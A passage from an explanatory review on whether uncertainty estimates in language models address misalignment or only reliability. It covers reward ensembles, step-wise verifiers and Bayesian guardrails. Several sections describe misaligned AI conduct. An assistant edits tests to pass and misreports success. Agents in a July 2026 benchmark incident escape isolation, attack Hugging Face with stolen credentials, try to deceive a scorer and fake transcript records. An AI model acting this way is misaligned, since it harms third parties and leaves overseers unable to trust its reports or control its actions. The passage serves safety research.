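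They use the standard split of entropy into mutual information and expected entropy, but treat the task the model infers from the examples, rather than the model's weights, as the unknown. They find the 20 attention heads (the parts of the network that pass information between tokens) that most affect the model's answers on the task. For each prompt, they sum these heads' activations into a "self-function vector", which represents the model's reading of the task, and add it to the hidden state a third of the way through the network. The entropy of the resulting prediction is their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and they subtract it from the entropy of the ordinary prediction to get the epistemic part.

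They tested this on multiple-choice questions about word meanings. Mislabelling some of the examples should raise aleatoric uncertainty, and rewording the question strangely should not change it. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the amount of each change, for two sizes of LLaMA 2.

| Score | Wrong labels, 7 billion weights | Wrong labels, 70 billion | Rewording, 7 billion | Rewording, 70 billion |
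| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-function vector | 0.167 | 0.798 | 0.148 | 0.026 |
| Ordinary entropy | 0.177 | 0.734 | 0.213 | 0.081 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.160 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.108 |

The method separated the two changes best in the larger model, but its lead over ordinary entropy was modest. In the 7-billion-weight model, it barely responded to wrong labels. The university's claim of consistent performance from 7 to 70 billion weights, reported by Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026), therefore overstates the results on this test. At detecting wrong answers to the same questions, the method beat semantic entropy in the smallest model (AUROC 0.899 against 0.859) but did worse in the 13-billion-weight model (0.889 against 0.904).

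Chung and colleagues concede that their vectors are only indirectly linked to a true posterior. They also use only one vector per prompt, so the epistemic remainder may not be positive. They tested prompts with confusing examples, but not questions that leave something out, like the one about France and the World Cup.

### Agents that act over many steps

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci's objection to two fixed categories of uncertainty applies most clearly to questions that leave out necessary information. An agent, a language model that can use tools or talk with a user to complete a task, can ask which World Cup the user means. That uncertainty is reducible only if the agent does not have to answer at once. The three researchers recommend work on such questions, on follow-up questions, and on ways of expressing uncertainty that convey more than a single number can.

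If an agent gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, it completes the task correctly only 36% of the time. A threshold that accepts answers with 95% confidence can therefore be too lax for an action early in a long task. Errors are often not independent, though. If an agent books travel to Cambridge in England for a user who meant Cambridge in Massachusetts, it may be rightly confident about every later step, given its first assumption. Checking each step separately would miss the mistake unless the check also covered that assumption.

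In work from the Oxford group, Ye, Melo and colleagues used a language model to judge each step of a mathematical solution, and introduced CoT Entropy to measure how uncertain the judge is. OATML reports that CoT Entropy outperformed existing measures and made the checking more robust. Mathematical steps are easier to judge than an agent's actions because their validity doesn't depend on what the user wanted.

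### What carried over from the Bayesian programme

Researchers ask almost the same question about language models that Gal posed in 2015, whether a model is making a sensible prediction or guessing at random. They also use almost the same entropy formulas, which researchers at Oxford applied to meanings and those at POSTECH to inferred tasks. They use the original tools for sampling weights much less. Laplace-LoRA applies them to a small part of a language model, but semantic entropy, stated confidence and rewards for declining all work with fixed weights.

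Weight posteriors could help most with errors that a model repeats in every sample. Neither Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, in their main experiments, nor Edeling and Coveney, in their preprint, tested them on such errors in a language model.

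## Whether uncertainty estimates address misalignment or only reliability, 2016–2026

An uncertainty estimate shows a user that a model may lack the knowledge to answer. Much of the concern about advanced AI is instead about systems that have the knowledge they need and use it to do something nobody wanted.

Suppose a programmer asks two coding assistants to repair a function that converts old calendar dates into modern ones. The first saw few examples of that calendar in training and writes a conversion that is a day out. The second can write a correct conversion, but it edits the test file so that the tests pass and reports that the function works. The programmer gets a broken function in both cases. The first case is a failure of reliability, while the second is misalignment because the assistant competently pursued passing the tests, which was not the programmer's aim.

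Sampling ten answers from each assistant would distinguish the two cases. The first assistant's conversions might fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.03 nats. If the second assistant edits the tests and reports success all ten times, its semantic entropy is 0.

Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, distinguishes intent alignment (getting a system to try to do what a person or institution wants) from impact alignment (getting it to succeed). The first assistant tried and failed, so it lacks only impact alignment. Uncertainty estimates clearly help with impact alignment, and the dispute is about whether they also help with intent alignment.

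Much of the Oxford group's recent safety work concerns misuse, in which a system does what a malicious user wants. AgentHarm, its benchmark of harmful requests to agents, and Deep Ignorance, its study of filtered training text, do not rely on uncertainty estimates.

### A system that is certain and misaligned

The argument that uncertainty estimates improve only reliability starts from the fact that predictive entropy, mutual information and semantic entropy all measure doubt about a prediction or an answer. The second assistant may have no doubt about dates, tests or what the programmer asked for, in which case a perfect estimate of its uncertainty would be low.

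Farquhar and colleagues accepted this limit when they restricted semantic entropy to arbitrary errors and excluded cases where a model misleads the user in pursuit of a reward. Comparing several networks does not remove the limit. If developers train five assistants with the same reward for passing tests, all five may learn to edit the test file. They will then disagree very little, like the networks that called a cow on a beach a camel.

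Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have a similar gap, because an assistant can edit a test file during an ordinary task. People can also evade such a detector by choosing inputs that look ordinary. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, listed by OATML, Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed this for services that let customers fine-tune a model. They built attacks from training and test samples that were each benign and unsurprising to the model, and hid the dangerous information in harmless variations of wording. They argue that any defence that inspects samples one at a time has this weakness.

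Stated confidence is also hard to trust because it comes from the system being assessed. An assistant that falsely reports that a function works can also report 99% confidence. Better calibration could even make a misaligned system more effective, because the system would judge more accurately which of its plans would succeed.

Critch was also sceptical, for different reasons. He scored ten research areas from 1 to 10 for how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or comparable harm. He gave out-of-distribution robustness, which covers much of Gal's programme, a 1, and gave interpretability and accountability an 8 each. He thought progress on robustness would mostly help companies deploy AI sooner, and that researchers in the field rarely consider how their technology will affect society.

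Critch's score is weak evidence about misalignment specifically. He did not argue that a misaligned system can be certain, and he gave the same score of 1 to preference learning, which teaches systems what people want. He put the largest share of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems having the wrong objective. He also called the scores entirely subjective.

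Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Critch's post that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so research that makes reliability easier to achieve would lead them to deploy more reliable systems. Critch replied that reliability outweighs the other qualities so heavily that progress on it mostly leads companies to release sooner. Neither offered data on how companies behave.

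### Goals that generalise wrongly

Alignment researchers counted unfamiliar inputs among their problems as early as 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed robustness to distributional shift alongside reward hacking, harmful side effects, unsafe exploration and the difficulty of supervising a system whose work takes a lot of time or money to check. A shift in the inputs can cause ordinary mistakes, but it can also reveal that a system learned the wrong goal.

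In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. Its training had rewarded getting the coin and going right equally, and the agent had learned to go right.

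In principle, epistemic uncertainty applies directly to this ambiguity. Suppose a posterior gave probability 0.5 to each goal. In the training levels, both goals lead to the same moves, so the uncertainty about the best move is zero. When the coin is to the left, one goal requires moving left and the other right, so the mutual information between the goal and the best move is 1 bit, and the agent could stop and ask. Developers could also use this score to choose which levels to add to the training set. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels reduced the fault.

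The method gives a warning only if it keeps both goals. Ordinary training settles on one, and if going right is easier to learn, every ensemble member may learn that goal. As with priors in out-of-distribution detection, the outcome depends on assumptions built into the networks.

Christiano wrote that, in general, developers want a system to keep a property such as honesty after training, but can test for it only in the situations available during training. He also wrote that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that testers would have recognised as a problem if it had appeared in training. On that view, robustness research bears on misalignment, because much of the difficulty comes from circumstances changing after training.

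Critch gave the example of AI systems performing a risky operation a million times. Being just 55% sure that none of these operations ends in disaster requires about 99.99994% confidence in each. He acknowledged that estimating this from a thousand safe trials in a changing environment is a problem of robustness to unfamiliar conditions. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 or 0.9 does not provide such assurance by itself.

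### Reward models that disagree

Developers use preference models as reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Reward hacking occurs when the language model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A reward model is trained on only some kinds of answer, so its epistemic uncertainty should be high on answers unlike those, and developers can use that uncertainty to reduce the reward.

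The usual method trains several reward models and scores each answer by the lowest reward any of them gives, or by the average reward minus a multiple of the variance. The invented scores below use a multiple of 0.1.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.1 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploits a flaw in model 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.7 |
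| Exploits a flaw in all three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging alone would score the answer that exploits model 1 higher than the good answer. Both cautious scores prevent this, but they don't help with the last answer, which all three models score too highly.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested cautious scoring in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement to detect when answers' scores kept rising while their quality fell. Cautious scoring almost eliminated this problem when the system picked the highest-scoring of many sampled answers. It also reduced the problem when they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, but preventing the problem entirely required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

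In the same year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning, which fits the idea that greater diversity reveals more errors. But all the members shared some flaws, which the language models learned to exploit. Reward ensembles therefore address misalignment only where the reward models make different mistakes.

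The Oxford group's contribution scores the steps of an argument instead of the whole answer. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had a language model act as judge and decide whether each step of a mathematical solution contains an error. The judge first writes a critique c and then a verdict e. Their measure, CoT Entropy (CoT for "chain of thought", the written reasoning), samples several critiques and computes the entropy of the averaged verdict:

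p(e) = Σ_c p(e | c) p(c)

If three critiques give error probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6 and its entropy is 0.97 bits, so the developer should not rely on the verdict.

They tested it on 1,152 steps from solutions to 150 competition problems, 129 of which contained errors. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, wrote ten critiques of each step. The table gives the AUROC for separating the judge's correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

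| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 |
| Similarity of the sampled texts, best version | 0.661 |
| Random score | 0.521 |
| Entropy of the wordings | 0.408 |
| P(True) | 0.329 |

CoT Entropy scored only 0.019 higher than text similarity, and across five runs the scores had standard deviations of 0.017 for CoT Entropy and 0.029 for text similarity. CoT Entropy had a clearer lead when the researchers discarded the most uncertain verdicts and measured how well the judge found errors among the rest. The judge was also weak, classifying 77.4% of the steps correctly. Calling every step correct would have been right on 88.9% of them, but would have found no errors.

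Ye and colleagues also split the total uncertainty into an aleatoric part and a part they call epistemic, which is the mutual information between critique and verdict. The total was best at detecting the judge's mistakes, and the epistemic part was almost as good. But every critique came from the same network with fixed weights, so the epistemic part measures how much the verdict depends on the critique and cannot reveal an error that the network repeats in all its critiques.

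"Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models" notes that learned judges are open to reward hacking and proposes uncertainty as a remedy, but leaves the test to future work. All the steps judged came from existing solutions, and no model had been trained to satisfy the judge. Such training would favour steps that the judge accepts whatever critique it writes. If every critique gave an error probability of 0.02, the entropy would be only 0.14 bits, whether or not the step was sound.

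Developers can avoid learned judges by having a program check the final answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes that such a checker leaves no uncertainty about the reward once the answer is known. It also notes that a reward of 1 certifies only that the checker accepted the answer, and the intermediate steps may still be invalid. The calendar assistant's tests are such a checker. Copies of the test suite would all agree, so a method that looks for disagreement would find nothing wrong with the edited file.

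### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

Another approach builds caution into how a system chooses actions. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter described an idealised Bayesian agent that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how the world works and follows the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. It can also defer to a mentor, such as a human. They proved that, under an assumption about the agent's hypotheses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability not cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Its results eventually match or exceed the mentor's, and it defers less and less often.

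The robust imitative planner that Filos and colleagues built for cars follows the same rule, choosing the path with the best worst-case score across several networks. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed moving the rule into a guardrail, a separate system that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

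The difficulty is that nobody knows which hypothesis is true. A simple version of the argument starts with the ratio of a hypothesis's posterior probability to its prior probability. By Bayes' rule, this equals p(D | M) / p(D), where M is the hypothesis and D the data. If M* is the true hypothesis, the inverse ratio, p(D) / p(D | M*), averages at most 1 over the data sets that M* could produce. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the data leave the true hypothesis with

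P(M* | D) ≥ δ · P(M*)

The guardrail keeps every hypothesis that meets this condition and uses the highest risk that any of them predicts:

risk bound = max P(harm | action, M), over all M with P(M | D) ≥ δ · P(M)

With probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is among those kept, and then the true risk cannot exceed the bound.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, and the guardrail considers three hypotheses about what the folder contains.

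| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | Chance of harm | Kept at δ = 0.05 | Kept at δ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary files | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| Some files still in use | 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| The only backup | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.9 | no | yes |

The risk is 1.2% under the ordinary Bayesian average. The cautious bound is 20% when δ is 0.05 and 90% when δ is 0.01. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 5% would allow the deletion based on the average but block it based on either bound.

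This method is more directly relevant to misalignment than semantic entropy because it uses the guardrail's uncertainty rather than the agent's. The guardrail can block an action even when the agent is confidently pursuing a bad aim, because it assesses what the action would do.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to meet. The guardrail's hypotheses must include the true one and give it a prior probability above zero. The guardrail must also compute the posterior, which nobody can do exactly for a large network. An ensemble of five networks covers only five hypotheses. Someone must define harm precisely enough for each hypothesis to predict it, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the guardrail. A very cautious guardrail may also block so much that people switch it off.

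In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a larger design called "Scientist AI". It would generate theories to explain data and answer questions while accounting for its uncertainty about those theories, and it could act as a guardrail for other systems. It would have no goals of its own, which is meant to keep the guardrail itself from being misaligned. The design is a research proposal, and the 2024 paper also ends with open problems that must be solved before its bounds could be used in a working guardrail.

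### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows which of these mechanisms might apply to current systems. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot.

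The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified vulnerability. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the target programs, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

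Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the correct flags. They also believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up a transcript check, and agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in. One agent reasoned that the activity was malicious and stayed out, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's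 machines but kept using stolen credentials.

The search for signs that agents understood the rules covered only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the attackers were copies of that model. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR did not report any uncertainty scores, so any claim about whether they would have flagged the attack is an inference. A measure of doubt about permission would probably have stayed low. If someone had asked these agents ten times whether their task allowed them to break into Hugging Face, most would probably have answered no each time, giving a semantic entropy near 0 for a correct answer. The agents attacked anyway, so training them to know the rules better would not have addressed the problem.

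A detector of unfamiliar inputs might have flagged the agents' first discovery of the message board, since they expressed great surprise in their recorded reasoning. But OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, sometimes during training. The situation may therefore have been less unfamiliar to the models than to their developers. The detector would also have flagged many harmless surprises among tens of thousands of agents.

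The agents did have a false belief about the scorer, and it is less clear what an uncertainty estimate would have shown about that. They had read the benchmark's paper, and the message board spread the same belief to new arrivals, so resampling their answers might have shown little variation. If they had known the truth, they might have submitted the flags and never attacked Hugging Face. That would have prevented harm to another company, but the agents would still have been cheating.

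Some agents estimated probabilities to help them pass the test. One considered tampering with the scoring process, but dropped the idea after putting the chance that this would ruin its own task at perhaps more than 20% and the benefit at under 5%. It was protecting its score, so it might have gone ahead with better odds.

In a case closer to referral, an agent found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private data set. It was unsure whether this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access), so it asked other agents on the message board to approve or veto the plan. According to METR, ethical constraints stopped the agents from pursuing it. Doubt did restrain an action here, but the agent had consulted others that were breaking the same rules, and referral protects people only if the question reaches someone with the authority and motive to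 say no.

A cautious guardrail outside the agents would probably have blocked the use of stolen credentials, but so would a much simpler monitor. Breaking into another company's servers is harmful under almost any plausible hypothesis, so both the average and worst-case risk would have been high. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its classifiers for dangerous cyber activity during these tests, and METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions.

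The worst-case rule would have mattered more at the start, when an agent created an odd directory in a shared software cache, because the average risk of that act would have looked tiny. A guardrail could have stopped it only if its hypotheses included agents using the cache to organise. That hypothesis was plausible, because other agents had already left messages there in June.

Any monitor that reads transcripts also depends on their accuracy. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had made one command appear in the record while a different one ran. These were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, and the preparation for them remained visible. An agent that perfected the technique could give a guardrail a false record of its actions, and even carefully computed probabilities would then be based on events that had not happened.
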